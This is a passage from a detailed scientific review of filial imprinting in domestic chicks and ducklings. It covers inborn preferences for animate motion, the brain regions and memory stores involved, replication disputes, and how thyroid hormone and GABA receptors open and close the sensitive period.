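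The untrained chicks' lack of a clear preference is also a problem, because the chicks in the 2005 experiment had one. Miura and Matsushima suggest that their smaller groups, the different strain or the earlier use of a treadmill might explain the difference. Age matters too, since random dots did not bring out the preference in five-day-old chicks that had lived in darkness.

Later work used solid objects as well as dots. In *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference* (Miura, Aoki and colleagues, 2018), chicks watched a video of a rotating red toy. All the chicks with a strong preference for biological motion had imprinted strongly on the toy, but some chicks imprinted on it without developing much of that preference. A thyroid hormone strengthened both the imprinting and the preference.

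There is some evidence that this preference affects what chicks learn. *Biological motion facilitates filial imprinting* (Miura and Matsushima, 2016) found that a walking hen made of coloured dots improved chicks' learning of its colour, and that scrambling the dots did not significantly reduce the benefit. In *Combined predisposed preferences for colour and biological motion* (Miura, Nishi and Matsushima, 2020), chicks watched two dot displays at once, one walking and the other gliding in a straight line. When the walking dots were red and the gliding dots yellow, the chicks came to prefer the red walker. When the colours were swapped, they did not come to prefer the yellow walker, presumably because of their liking for red. But chicks that had first watched a rigidly moving toy did learn to prefer the yellow walker.

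This result suggests how a chick might recover if the first moving thing it sees is artificial. Seeing that object can make the chick more likely to attach itself later to something that moves like an animal. The groups contained only about ten chicks each, so the result needs repeating.

### Simpler signs of life

A walking pattern is one of several cues to animacy, features that usually distinguish living things from other objects. Some cues are much simpler, such as starting, speeding up or turning without being pushed. In 2010 Mascalzoni and colleagues reported that chicks preferred an object that seemed to start moving by itself to one that moved because another object had hit it.

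Chicks also respond to changes of speed. Versace, Ragusa and Vallortigara (2019), in *A transient time window for early predispositions in newborn chicks*, put each chick in a running wheel between two screens for half an hour. On each screen a red disc crossed from side to side, already moving when it appeared and still moving when it left. Both discs had the same average speed, but one moved at a steady 4.64 cm a second, while the other moved at 3.37 cm a second, sped up to 19.64 for the middle third of its path, then returned to its original speed. In earlier control experiments, the preference for a disc that changed speed had disappeared when chicks could not see the change, so they were not just choosing a disc that moved at a particular speed.

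Within a day of hatching, the 88 chicks that moved during the test did 59% of their running towards the disc that changed speed. Individual scores varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. A common measure of effect size divides the average distance from chance by this spread:

effect size = (59 − 50) ÷ 28.9 ≈ 0.31

This effect is fairly small by the usual conventions. It had disappeared two days later, when the older chicks ran more overall but did only 49% of their running towards the changing disc. They had stayed in darkness until the test, so visual experience cannot have caused the decline. The first-day test used three breeds that had been kept apart for 20 years, and Versace and colleagues found no overall difference between them.

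Naive chicks also preferred discs moving upward to discs moving downward in *A spontaneous gravity prior*. They strongly preferred the downward discs to a blank screen, so they were not avoiding them. *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, however, reports that slow movement had no special attraction for naive chicks. In tests of 300 chicks, females preferred objects without a stable front and back to objects with one, the opposite of what the experimenters had expected. Animals can be both orderly and unpredictable, so an explanation based on animacy could fit either result.

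The most ambitious claim concerns social interaction. In *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024) gave 240 naive chicks a choice between two pairs of walking hens shown as moving dots, one pair face to face and the other back to back. Over half an hour, females spent more time near the face-to-face pair, while males showed no preference. Zanon and colleagues relate this difference to the stronger social motivation of females in a species whose adult males hold territories.

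The effect was small, at 0.2 on the same scale, and there was no effect on which pair the chicks approached first. The difference between the sexes only just reached significance (p = 0.047). The experimenters calculated a statistical power of 60%, which means that a repetition with as many females would miss an effect of this size about four times in ten. The sexes could differ in their response to a simple visual feature, so a preference found only in females need not depend on the meaning of the scene, as the experimenters argue it must. Until someone varies the positions of the heads and the directions of walking separately, it is too early to conclude that chicks recognise an interaction.

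### Brain regions that respond to animate movement

Most of the evidence from naive chicks' brains comes from counting cells that contain c-Fos, a protein that neurons produce after they have been active. The chick watches something for a few minutes. About an hour later, the experimenters kill it and examine thin slices of its brain. The method shows which regions were active, but not what effect that activity had.

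These experiments have focused on the social behaviour network, a set of connected regions, mostly below the pallium, that regulate social behaviour in birds and mammals. It includes the septum, the preoptic area of the hypothalamus and part of the amygdala. In two experiments from 2017, the septum and the preoptic area were more active in chicks that had seen a live chick moving, or a simple object changing speed, than in chicks shown a less lifelike movement. Summarising such work in *Functional MRI of imprinting memory*, Behroozi, Lorenzi and colleagues (2024) link the septum to movement and the nucleus taeniae, part of the amygdala, to face-like patterns.

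Point-light displays gave more mixed results. Lorenzi, Nadalin and colleagues (2024), in *Noncortical coding of biological motion in newborn chicks' brain*, showed 32 naive chicks either the walking hen or the rigid rotating hen for 15 minutes. In females, the left preoptic area had about 1,352 active cells per square millimetre after the walking hen and 807 after the rotating one. The left nucleus taeniae showed the reverse, with 1,186 after the walking hen and 1,755 after the rotating one. Activity did not differ between the two displays in the septum, in any region in males, or in any region on the right side of the brain.

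There were only 15 females. The experimenters compared three regions on two sides of the brain in two sexes, and neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for twelve comparisons. The preoptic result is more believable because it agrees with the earlier experiments. The nucleus taeniae might have responded to the rotating hen's shape or, as Lorenzi and colleagues also suggest, to fear of it. They also cite evidence against the idea that the embryo's own movements in the egg provide the relevant experience. Blocking these movements with a drug did not affect the later preference for biological motion.

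The pallium may be involved as well. In *Neural correlates of innate preference for upward motion*, Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2026) recorded from 213 neurons in the caudolateral nidopallium, where they and others had earlier found neurons selective for faces. Forty of the neurons responded differently to discs moving up and down, and 31 of these responded more strongly to upward movement. The activity of the 40 neurons also predicted how the chicks raised their heads as a disc rose. But the neurons came from two chicks, which were a week old and had been trained to watch still discs for food. Kobylkov and Vallortigara think learning is unlikely to have produced the bias, but they cannot rule it out.

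Together, the experiments make it likely that brain regions below the pallium respond to some forms of animate movement without prior visual experience. Nobody has yet shown that a chick needs any of these regions to prefer a walking hen.

### Can other experimenters repeat the results?

The sex differences are a reason for caution because they vary between experiments. In the 2012 experiment, moving dots of any kind brought out the preference in males but not in females. With the rotating toy, Miura and colleagues found no sex difference and combined the sexes. The face-to-face preference and the brain responses to hens shown as dots appeared only in females, but these were from a different strain. Sex and strain may matter this much, but small groups would also produce such a changing pattern by chance.

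The dispute over whether chicks can learn the order of shapes in a sequence shows how hard such questions are to settle. In 2016 Santolin and colleagues reported that they can. After two hours with a stream in which certain shapes always followed certain others, chicks spent only 37% of a six-minute test near the familiar order, which meant they preferred a new one.

Wood, Johnson and Wood (2019) could not reproduce this result in *Automated Study Challenges the Existence of a Foundational Statistical-Learning Ability*. They raised 12 chicks in chambers with screens for walls and tracked them with cameras day and night. The chicks watched the sequence for a week, and in the second week each had 140 tests of 40 minutes. They spent 49.4% of their time near the familiar order, and no individual chick reliably distinguished it from the others. The same chicks spent 65.2% of their time near familiar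 shapes when the alternative was new shapes, so the method could detect learning.

The original team replied in *Statistical learning in domestic chicks is modulated by strain and sex* (Santolin, Rosa-Salva and colleagues, 2020). They tested 128 chicks of a new strain for six minutes each. Females spent 64% of their time near the familiar order, and males 46%, which did not differ reliably from chance. Santolin and colleagues suggest that Wood and colleagues missed the effect by combining males that preferred novelty with females that preferred familiarity. They also argue that the first few minutes of a chick's choices are the most informative, and that long testing lets the chick imprint on the new sequence too.

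The argument about long testing is reasonable. The argument about sex is weaker, because opposite preferences should have been visible in individual chicks. Santolin and colleagues answer that long testing would have hidden these preferences too. Their result also differed from the original, in which both sexes had preferred the new order. If a preference in either direction, in either sex, counts as a success, chance will produce successes fairly often. But the automated experiment used much longer exposure and older chicks, so it was not a close repetition, and the dispute remains open.

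None of this directly tested preferences for movement, but most of the evidence for those preferences comes from similarly short tests, and much of it from overlapping teams. The basic preference for biological motion has the best support. The 2005 experiments used large groups, and Miura and Matsushima's separate laboratory found some confirmation, at least in chicks that had watched something move. The preference for changes of speed has appeared in more than one experiment, but those also came from related teams. The automated method would need changes to test either preference, because both seem to fade within days of hatching, before a chick could complete a week of tests. An independent laboratory could check them better by testing several hundred chicks of known sex once each, after stating in advance which display it expects each sex to prefer.

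## How a chick learns one particular object

A predisposition can lead a chick to a hen, but the chick still has to learn which hen is its own. To study this learning separately, experimenters have mostly used objects that have no face and do not move like an animal. Rotating red boxes and blue cylinders have been common choices for decades.

### The standard experiment

In the standard experiment, a chick hatched in darkness spends an hour or two in a running wheel in front of one of these objects, then chooses between them, usually the next day. Experimenters often play a recording of a hen's call during training because it makes visual imprinting more effective. They don't play it during the choice test, so the chick has to choose by sight.

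Half of the chicks train on the box and half on the cylinder. The results are easiest to interpret if the two objects are about equally attractive. According to Bolhuis, red and blue are more effective than yellow and green at getting young birds to approach. Ducklings also respond to size, following objects larger than a matchbox but pecking at smaller ones.

The chick gets no obvious reward for any of this. Eckhard Hess suggested a "law of effort", in which the birds that worked hardest to follow an object became most attached to it. Bateson and Jaeckel tested this in 1974 and found only a weak correlation between how much chicks ran during training and how strongly they later preferred the object, so effort explains little of the difference among chicks.

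Approaching an object is also different from recognising it. Aoki, Mori and colleagues (2022), in *Imprintability of Newly Hatched Domestic Chicks on an Artificial Object*, separated the two by replacing the wheel with a disc that recorded each tenth of a turn. The chicks watched a 20-second film on repeat for two hours, with a break after the first. In the film, a yellow object appeared, stayed still for four seconds, turned and made sounds for six, and was still again before it vanished. Chicks aged 30 hours at first ran mainly when the object was moving. In the second hour they ran towards it more often while it was still, and in a later test they ran further towards a still yellow object than towards a still blue one. Chicks aged 24 hours ran about as much during training, but had lower preference scores.

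Aoki and colleagues treat these as three successive stages of learning, but one result does not fit a strict sequence. Although 18-hour-old chicks ran much less than 30-hour-old chicks in the second hour of training, their preference scores were not significantly lower.

### What longer exposure adds

A preference formed in 15 minutes of training lasts at least two days, but it is easier to disturb than one formed in an hour, even when the preference scores are much the same. McCabe and others found this when they gave some chicks from each group 30 minutes with the unfamiliar object on the day after training, while the rest stayed in the dark.

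The half-hour with the new object significantly reduced the preference of chicks trained for 15 minutes, but not of those trained for 60. Each of the four groups had only about nine chicks, so the test could have missed a smaller loss in the 60-minute group. But a direct comparison showed that the chicks trained for 15 minutes lost significantly more of their preference than those trained for 60 (p = 0.016).

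With longer exposure, chicks also learn finer detail. The box and cylinder differ so much that a chick can tell them apart after learning very little about either. Two stuffed jungle fowl with similar plumage are harder to tell apart, but after four 50-minute sessions with one of them, chicks preferred it to the other. A chick needs this sort of learning to find its mother among other hens, and a preference test between the box and cylinder would not detect it.

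### Familiarity and slight novelty

Chicks can prefer a new object before they come to prefer the familiar one. In one experiment described by McCabe, chicks saw either a red or a yellow object and could then press a pedal to see one of the two colours. After 15 minutes of exposure, they pressed to see the new colour. After 30 minutes they still tended to favour it, but less strongly, and after 60 minutes they chose the familiar one.

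Patrick Bateson proposed a model to explain this temporary interest in new things. As a chick watches an object, it becomes more attracted to that object, and also to anything that looks slightly different from it. Meanwhile it gets better at telling objects apart, so a smaller and smaller difference is enough to seem new. In the simplest version of the model, all these changes happen at a constant rate. Let *W* be the greatest possible difference between two objects, and *T* the time it takes the chick to learn the training object so well that slight novelty no longer exists for it. After a time *t*, the difference that the chick finds most attractive is:

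*d* = *W* × (1 − *t* ÷ *T*)

At first the attraction of slight novelty is too weak to override the chick's preference for the training object. Later it becomes strong enough that the chick temporarily prefers a slightly different object. When *t* reaches *T*, *d* is zero, and nothing counteracts the chick's growing preference for the familiar object.

The model also predicts that the more closely a new object resembles the training object, the later the chick should prefer it. If *T* is 60 minutes, an object that differs from the training object by half of *W* will match the most attractive difference after 30 minutes, and one that differs by a quarter of *W* will match it after 45. Nobody has tested this rigorously, because it is hard to make a series of objects that differ by suitable amounts.

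The existing evidence fits the model, but it also fits the simpler idea that a chick's response to an unchanging sight weakens for a time. Bateson and Gabriel Horn later suggested adding such an effect to a different model of imprinting. Whichever explanation is right, the behaviour would help a chick following a hen to learn gradually what she looks like from every direction. Once familiar with her side, for example, the chick would move to where it could see her back.

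### Joining several views into one hen

A chick needs to link the different views it collects of the same animal, and it seems to use timing to do this. In 1974 Chantrey showed chicks two objects in alternation. Some chicks saw one object for seven seconds and, after an eight-second gap, the other for seven seconds. Others saw the objects in half-hour blocks. The total exposure was the same. The chicks then had to learn that only one of the objects led to food, and those that had seen the objects in quick succession took longer. Chantrey concluded that they had classed the two objects together.

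Honey and Bateson used stimuli more like a real hen, the side and back views of a stuffed jungle fowl, and rewarded chicks with a little warmth. Rapid alternation between the views again made it harder for chicks to learn to treat them differently. This would be expected if the chicks had taken the views for parts of the same thing, since a real hen shows her side and back within seconds of each other as she turns.

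Slower learning is only indirect evidence of joining, because rapid alternation might have made the details of either view harder to learn. In another of Chantrey's experiments, chicks that had seen two colours in quick succession behaved similarly towards both, which gives the idea some support. But McCabe also cites an experiment with other objects and conditions in which the effect did not appear, so it may depend on what the chicks see.

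### Where the chick stores the memory

Horn, Bateson and McCabe found the IMM by looking for a chemical trace of learning. They gave chicks radioactive uracil, which cells build into RNA as an early step in making new proteins. The more a chick had learned about the imprinting object, the more RNA its IMM had made. Later work, much of it from the same group, tested the region in other ways.

Removing the IMM on both sides before training prevents chicks from imprinting on the box or the cylinder and from learning to recognise one stuffed fowl among others. The chicks can still learn to choose one of two visual patterns for a reward, so they can still see and learn some things. The drug D-AP5 provides similar evidence without destroying tissue. It blocks NMDA receptors, molecules that help connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together. Chicks injected with D-AP5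 in the IMM did not imprint, although their sight and movement seemed normal.

Recordings show that the IMM changes with experience. A day after chicks had spent 100 minutes with either the box or the cylinder, more sites in their IMM responded to that object than in untrained chicks. There was no such increase for the other object.

Many other measurements from the IMM correlate with preference scores, but a correlation need not mean that learning caused the change. Some chicks may have been better learners from the start. McCabe describes a way to tell the difference, based on how much a measurement varies between chicks:

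variance in trained chicks = variance explained by preference score + remaining variance

Suppose the measurement has a variance of 100 in untrained chicks. If training changes the measurement in proportion to how much each chick learns, it adds variance. The total might rise to 150, of which preference scores explain 50, leaving the original 100. If the measurement instead reflects how well a chick could already learn, training adds no variance. The total stays at 100, and if preference scores explain a third of it, about 67 remains. Remaining variance below the untrained level is therefore a sign that the difference between chicks existed before training.

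The activity marker c-Fos passed this test after an hour of training, so its increase in the IMM probably came from learning. One small RNA molecule failed the test. Its level was lower in chicks that learned well, and the remaining variance was smaller than in untrained chicks, which suggests that it affects how well a chick will learn. The method needs fairly large groups because a small experiment could easily miss a drop in variance.

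Experimenters have also tried to create a preference directly. They put electrodes in the IMM and stimulated it for a total of five hours with bursts of electrical pulses, at either 1.5 or 4.5 bursts a second. They then placed each chick in the middle of a two-metre track with a light at each end, one flashing 1.5 times a second and the other 4.5 times. During the ten-minute test, the chicks tended to approach the light that flashed at the rate of their stimulation. Stimulating two other forebrain areas that receive visual information had no such effect.

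These chicks preferred a rate of flashing that they had never seen. Damage to the IMM might prevent imprinting by interrupting a process elsewhere, but if the IMM were only a relay, it is hard to see how activity there could have produced this preference when activity in the visual areas did not. However, a flashing rate is much simpler to remember than the look of a hen, and the result does not show how the IMM records shape or colour.

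### Sleep after training

The number of IMM neurons that respond to the training object rises soon after training, falls again within hours, and reaches about three times its original level after a day. In 2008 McCabe and others tested whether sleep affects this process by recording from the same neurons for about 20 hours. The chicks trained on the red box for two separate hours. From the fifth to the eleventh hour after training began, one group rested in darkness. The other group was also kept in darkness, but each chick's running wheel turned slowly for a minute at some point in every half-hour to prevent long sleep. The groups then swapped treatments for another six hours.

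The chicks that rested first had a mean preference score of 84.8 at the end, compared with 56.2 for those disturbed first, which was not reliably different from 50. The standard errors were large (10.1 and 6.2 points), so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the design was good because both groups had the same amount of disturbance. General tiredness would have lowered the scores of the chicks that rested first, since they had just missed their sleep. The neurons showed the same pattern. In the chicks that rested first, about twice as many neurons responded to the box as at the first test, while in the others the number fell back to about its starting level.

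A later experiment found that weak electrical stimulation could protect the memory. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, training raised the mean score from 39.8 to 73.0. All the chicks then had six hours of disturbed sleep, and some received the current through electrodes in the skull for the first three hours. In later tests, chicks without the current averaged 64.1 and those with it 73.2. The current alternated either 0.75 times a second, a rhythm found in deep sleep, or six times a second, close to a rhythm that had been stronger in the chicks' own early sleep. Both rates worked equally well, so the result doesn't show that either rhythm has a special role.

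The rise and fall in the number of responding neurons is hard to explain with a simple theory of memory that goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb. In this theory, neurons that are active together strengthen their connections and become a lasting group, so their response should increase steadily as the memory forms. Pairs of IMM neurons should also become more synchronised after training, but McCabe notes that they did not. The memory may still depend on stronger connections, though the cells involved seem to change during the first day.

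### The left and right IMM

Experimenters found that the left and right IMM have different roles by removing them one at a time. If they removed the right IMM soon after training, the chick still recognised the object, but it lost its preference when they removed the left IMM a day later. If they removed the left IMM first and the right about a day later, the chick kept its preference. The memory had become available somewhere else while the right IMM was still in place. Horn's group called this unknown place S′ ("S prime").

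S′ seems to do more than store a second copy of the memory. Honey and colleagues compared chicks that had a left IMM but no working S′ with chicks that had S′ but no IMM. Both groups could recognise the imprinting object, but only the chicks with S′ found two objects harder to tell apart after seeing them in rapid alternation. Recognising an object and joining different sights into one may therefore depend on different parts of the brain.

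Researchers disagree about how long the left IMM keeps the memory. Behroozi and colleagues call it a temporary store and say the right IMM helps to transfer the memory to S′ within about six hours. McCabe describes the left IMM as a long-term store. The lesion experiments support McCabe's account, at least for the first day, because a chick without its right IMM still depends on the left one 24 hours after training. They do not rule out a later transfer in a chick with an intact brain.

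Behroozi and colleagues looked for S′ by scanning the brains of 17 awake chicks. Nine had lived with a red ball for two days and eight with a blue one, and all saw both colours in the scanner. In the red-trained chicks, several regions were more active for red than for blue, including the hippocampus, the medial striatum and the caudolateral nidopallium, where others have found neurons selective for faces. Behroozi and colleagues suggest that these regions together form the long-term store.

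Their own controls make this doubtful. Responses to red did not differ significantly between chicks trained on red and chicks trained on blue. In a separate behavioural test, chicks liked red whichever colour they had trained on. The activity could therefore reflect a liking for red that does not depend on memory. The scans show that awake chicks can be imaged, but the location of S′ is still unknown.

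### Learning and predisposition as separate mechanisms

Damage to the IMM impairs imprinting without abolishing the attraction to a stuffed fowl, and so does the drug DSP4, which depletes the chemical messenger noradrenaline. Bolhuis, McCabe and Horn reported in 1986 that the male hormone testosterone also has different effects on different filial preferences. Chicks with more testosterone in their blood have a stronger preference for the fowl, and injecting it increases that preference further.

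Damage, a toxin and a hormone affect the two preferences so differently that one mechanism is unlikely to produce both. The lesion and DSP4 results alone could mean only that the attraction to the fowl is stronger and therefore harder to remove. But chicks trained on a red box after the predisposition's sensitive period has ended still become attached to the box and do not later shift towards the fowl. This helps to exclude that explanation, because it shows that learning can occur without the predisposition as well as the other way round.

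In chicks with undamaged brains, the two influences seem to add together. In the 1985 experiment in which chicks trained on the fowl or the box, a third group saw only white light. The experimenters tested chicks from each group either 2 or 24 hours after training. Bolhuis sets out the result as a sum, which amounts to this:

preference for the fowl = preference of chicks that saw only light + effect of training

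The first term rose between the two tests as the predisposition developed. The effect of training stayed the same, raising the preference in chicks trained on the fowl and lowering it in chicks trained on the box. Simple addition described these chicks' preferences well, although it can only be an approximation because a percentage cannot rise above 100.

The predisposition also does not determine what the chick can learn. In 1989 Bolhuis, Johnson and Horn let chicks develop their preference for the fowl, then trained them on the red box. The chicks still learned the box's features, which they should not have done if the predisposition allowed only fowl-like things into memory. Nor does a realistic object speed up learning, since both chicks and ducklings need more time with a stuffed bird than with an artificial object to reach a similar preference score.

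Separate mechanisms can still affect each other. One experiment compared chicks that preferred an intact stuffed fowl with chicks that preferred a scrambled one. For unknown reasons, the IMM was less active in the first group, although a chick does not need its IMM to prefer the intact fowl.

In 1994 Bateson and Horn simulated a three-layer network to model how the two mechanisms might control the same behaviour. The first layer analyses features such as colour and shape, the second learns to recognise particular combinations, and the third makes the chick approach or withdraw. A connection becomes stronger when the units at both ends are active, and weaker when only the receiving unit is active. Some connections run directly from the first layer to the units that trigger approach, and these can carry a predisposition. Deleting the second layer has much the same effect as removing a chick's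 IMM. The network no longer imprints, but it keeps its predispositions and can still learn simple associations.

The model reproduces many other results, but Bateson and Horn knew most of them when they built it, which makes the agreement weaker evidence for the model. A later check was more independent. Bateson and Horn had assumed that connections strengthen four times as fast as they weaken, and an experiment in which chicks met one object after another gave an estimate of 4.3 times. McCabe cautions that this estimate depends on several assumptions.

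### Can ducklings learn "same" and "different"?

A chick that prefers the red box might have learned its colour, its shape, its size or all three. Young birds might also learn relations between things and then recognise those relations in new objects.

Martinho and Kacelnik (2016), in *Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of "same or different"*, tested whether newly hatched mallards can imprint on a relation between objects. Each duckling spent 25 minutes in an arena with a moving pair of objects, which were either identical or different in shape or colour. After half an hour in the dark, it spent ten minutes with two new pairs, one matched and one mismatched. A duckling trained on two red spheres, for example, might choose between a pair of blue spheres and a pair made up of one purple and one orange sphere. All three colours would be new to it, so a preference for the blue pair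 would have to come from something more general than colour.

According to Life Lines' *Study suggests ducklings understand same vs different* (2016), 32 of 47 ducklings (68%) followed the pair with the familiar relation when the objects varied in shape, and 45 of 66 (also 68%) did so when they varied in colour. Wright and Kelly (2017), in *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning*, contrast this with monkeys and pigeons, which took 3,000 to 4,000 trials to learn a same-or-different task with just eight pictures and needed many more pictures before they could apply the rule fully to new ones. The difference in speed is striking, but the tests measured different things. The monkeys and pigeons eventually answered correctly in 80% to 85% of trials, while the ducklings' 68% is the proportion of birds that favoured one pair, a much lower standard.

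In *Comment on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"*, Hupé (2017) reanalysed the data with a method he considered more robust and questioned the conclusion. The same year, Jan Langbein and Birger Puppe objected that many ducklings had divided their approaches between the pairs more or less at random, and so had shown no real preference. Martinho replied that he and Kacelnik were confident in their results but would repeat the experiment and take account of the comments.

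The objection about random approaches is stronger against the claim that a typical duckling learned a concept than against the claim that training had some effect on the group. If all 113 ducklings had been choosing at random, 77 or more would favour the familiar relation in far fewer than one experiment in a thousand. Ducklings without a preference should divide evenly between the pairs, so they would weaken a real effect rather than create a false one. But this count gives a duckling that barely favoured one pair the same weight as one that followed it throughout, so it is weak evidence about what a typical duckling learned. Hupé's reanalysis casts doubt even on the group effect, which makes an independent repetition important.

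In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity*, Martinho-Truswell, McGregor and Kacelnik (2019) trained 12 ducklings on three cubes with multicoloured faces and 12 on three cubes that were each a single colour, and left another 12 untrained. Each duckling then chose between a new multicoloured cube and a new plain one in five tests of two and a half minutes each. In the first test, 10 of the 12 ducklings trained on multicoloured cubes approached the multicoloured one more often, but this group's preference had disappeared by the fifth test. In the first test, the ducklings trained on plain cubes did not differ from the untrained group.

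The fading is not surprising, because the ducklings were still young enough to imprint on the cubes they saw during the tests. The one-sided result is more of a problem, because if ducklings learn how varied an object's colours are, training on plain cubes should also have had an effect. Martinho-Truswell and colleagues suggest that ducklings may have an inborn liking for variety, which is plausible since a female mallard has mottled plumage. They also point out that the multicoloured test cube shared colours with the training cubes. They doubt that this explains the result, because the plain cube's colour was also familiar to those ducklings, but a test with entirely new colours would settle the question.

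The follow-up also offers a simpler explanation of the 2016 result. Two matching objects form a more symmetrical and less varied group than two different ones, and Martinho-Truswell and colleagues accept that ducklings may respond to that instead of comparing the objects. Noticing how varied something looks does not require the abstract reasoning that Martinho and Kacelnik originally claimed. But it would still be a fairly general kind of learning, and useful to a bird whose mother changes shape whenever she turns or spreads her wings. Chicks that have seen an object turn through part of a circle can also recognise it from new angles, which is further evidence that young birds learn more than a set of snapshots.

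Experiments with sounds have not provided clearer evidence. In *Imprinting on time-structured acoustic stimuli in ducklings* (2021), ducklings had only a weak bias towards the length of silence they had heard between sounds during training. When one of the choices was a duck's call, they went to it even if its timing was unfamiliar. For visual objects, researchers could separate the two explanations by letting ducklings choose between two identical multicoloured objects and two plain objects of different colours. A duckling that had learned "same" should follow the multicoloured pair, while one that had learned to prefer less variety should follow the plain pair.

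## What opens and closes the period for imprinting

A day-old chick can learn to recognize a rotating object in two hours, but a four-day-old chick that has always lived in darkness may learn nothing in the same time. One explanation is that an internal clock makes the brain ready to learn at a certain stage of development and later ends that readiness, whatever the chick has seen. Another is that imprinting itself ends the period, because a chick attached to one object treats others as strange and avoids them. There is good evidence for both, but the clock mainly affects whether a chick can learn a new object, while imprinting mainly affects whether it will approach one.

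When the period starts depends heavily on development. McCabe notes that ducklings' readiness to imprint is closely related to the time since their embryos began to develop, although hatching itself may contribute. Experience can also help, as half an hour of white light before training makes imprinting more effective in dark-reared chicks, perhaps by activating the visual pathways.

### Thyroid hormone before and during training

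The best-supported chemical signal for the start of the period is the thyroid hormone triiodothyronine (T3). The thyroid gland makes a less active hormone, thyroxine (T4), which an enzyme called Dio2 converts to T3. The T3 in a chick embryo's blood rises ninefold between the nineteenth day of incubation and the moment, about a day later, when its beak breaks into the egg's air chamber (De Groef, Grommen and Darras, 2013, *Hatching the Cleidoic Egg*). Thyroid hormones also help the chick to start using its lungs, draw in its yolk sac and hatch. The rise in T3 therefore comes at about the time a chick will need to find a parent. In songbirds and other birds that hatch helpless, thyroid hormones instead rise over the days or weeks after hatching.

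Yamaguchi, Aoki and colleagues (2012), in *Thyroid hormone determines the start of the sensitive period of imprinting*, found that T3 in the chick's brain starts to rise six days before hatching, peaks around hatching and returns to background level by the fifth day after hatching. Imprinting raises T3 further. An hour of training increased the activity of the gene for Dio2, especially in the walls of the brain's small blood vessels. Trained chicks had 1.7 times as much T3 in their brains as chicks left in the dark or chicks in the training chamber with the light going on and off but no object. The groups had similar amounts of thyroid hormone in their blood, so the extra T3 probably came from conversion in the brain.

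Chicks that learned well in a shortened training session had more T3 in their brains than chicks that learned poorly. This could mean that T3 helps learning or that learning raises T3, so Yamaguchi and colleagues also blocked its production. Chicks injected with iopanoic acid, a Dio2 inhibitor, half an hour before training did not imprint normally, and an injection into the IMM had the same effect. Extra T3 strengthened imprinting even in chicks that had received the inhibitor, but extra T4 did so only when Dio2 could convert it to T3. This is good evidence that the chick needs T3 itself in the brain.

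Hormone levels before hatching also matter. In *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching* (2023), Serizawa, Aoki and colleagues injected eggs with a drug that blocks thyroid hormone production on each of the last three days before hatching. The embryos had less T4 in their blood 12 hours before hatching, but the level was normal an hour after hatching. When training began 30 hours after hatching, the chicks approached the object about as much as untreated chicks did in the first hour, but they lost interest in the second and later had lower preference scores. Since the shortage had ended more than a day before training, it probably affected how the brain prepared for learning. However, the behavioural experiment used only 21 chicks, and T4 in the blood is an indirect measure of T3 in the brain.

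### Reopening the period with an injection

To find out when the period closes, Yamaguchi and colleagues kept chicks in darkness until a chosen day, then trained them with a rotating yellow Lego block in two separate one-hour sessions. An hour later, they let each chick choose between the yellow block and a red one in a T-shaped maze. They scored its preference as the seconds it spent near the yellow block minus the seconds it spent near the red one. In a two-minute test, this score can range from −120 to 120, with zero meaning no preference. Other laboratories use a percentage instead.

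Untreated chicks could imprint during the first three days but not on day 4. Chicks injected with T3 half an hour before training developed a strong preference on day 4 or day 6. The injection no longer worked on days 8 and 10. The standard dose raised blood T3 to about 20 nanograms per millilitre, and the doses that worked on day 4 produced levels similar to those of a normal day-old chick. The groups were small, mostly 5 to 18 chicks.

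Several controls suggest that T3 acted on learning. It had no effect when given after training, so it did not simply make chicks choose more decisively in the maze. It also had no effect in chicks without a working IMM. Injecting caffeine, noradrenaline, serotonin, dopamine or testosterone into the IMM did not reopen the period, which counts against a general effect of arousal. However, the experimenters tested only one dose of each, in five to seven chicks.

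The effect of T3 also lasted far longer than the hormone itself, which has a half-life of about an hour and a half in a chick's blood. Chicks that received T3 on day 1 and were then returned to the dark without training could imprint on day 4 and on day 8. Chicks that received it on day 4 could also imprint on day 8. Yamaguchi and colleagues call this lasting effect "memory priming". It explains why a chick can learn on day 8 if it received extra T3 earlier, but not if it first receives it that day.

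According to McCabe, added thyroid hormone cannot extend the period beyond about ten days after hatching. Something else must therefore help to close it. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that insulation growing around nerve fibres may fix the circuits in place, as it seems to in the visual cortex of mice, but they did not test this in chicks.

T3 also affects other kinds of learning. Chicks that had imprinted or received T3 on day 1 were better on day 4 at learning to peck blue beads, which produced water, instead of green ones, which did not. *Perihatch surge of thyroid hormone drives cognitive flexibility in newborn chicks* (2024) later reported that imprinted chicks did better than unimprinted ones when the experimenters switched or reversed a task, and that T3 gave unimprinted chicks a similar advantage. T3 may therefore prepare the young brain for several kinds of learning rather than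 act as a switch for imprinting alone.

### Two receptors for the same messenger

T3 acts within half an hour, which is probably too fast for its usual route of changing which genes a cell uses. In *GABA-A and GABA-B Receptors in Filial Imprinting*, Aoki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2018) looked for a faster route in the brain's response to GABA, a chemical messenger that generally makes neurons less active. GABA acts on two types of receptor, GABA-A and GABA-B. Between days 1 and 5, the chick's cerebral hemispheres produce more GABA-A receptors and fewer GABA-B receptors. Most of the large neurons the team examined in the IMM had both types.

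They then injected drugs into the IMM shortly before training on day 1, when chicks normally learn, or on day 4, when they normally do not.

| Effect of the drug | Training on day 1 | Training on day 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activates GABA-A receptors | Impaired imprinting | No clear effect |
| Blocks GABA-A receptors | No clear effect | Made imprinting possible |
| Activates GABA-B receptors | No clear effect | Made imprinting possible |
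| Blocks GABA-B receptors | Impaired imprinting | No clear effect |

Drug experiments in chicks are consistent with GABA-B receptors supporting imprinting and GABA-A receptors suppressing it. On day 4, small doses of a GABA-A blocker and a GABA-B activator had no effect separately, but together they made imprinting possible. Chicks given full doses of drugs that activated both receptors did not imprint.

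Aoki and colleagues propose that the two GABA receptors have opposite effects because GABA-A receptors directly inhibit the large IMM neurons, while GABA-B receptors reduce the release of GABA onto those neurons and weaken the GABA-A response. Activating GABA-B receptors would then remove some of the inhibition. Experiments on slices of chick brain in *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* support this idea. A drug that activates GABA-B receptors brought out a sustained response involving NMDA receptors, which chicks need in the IMM to imprint.

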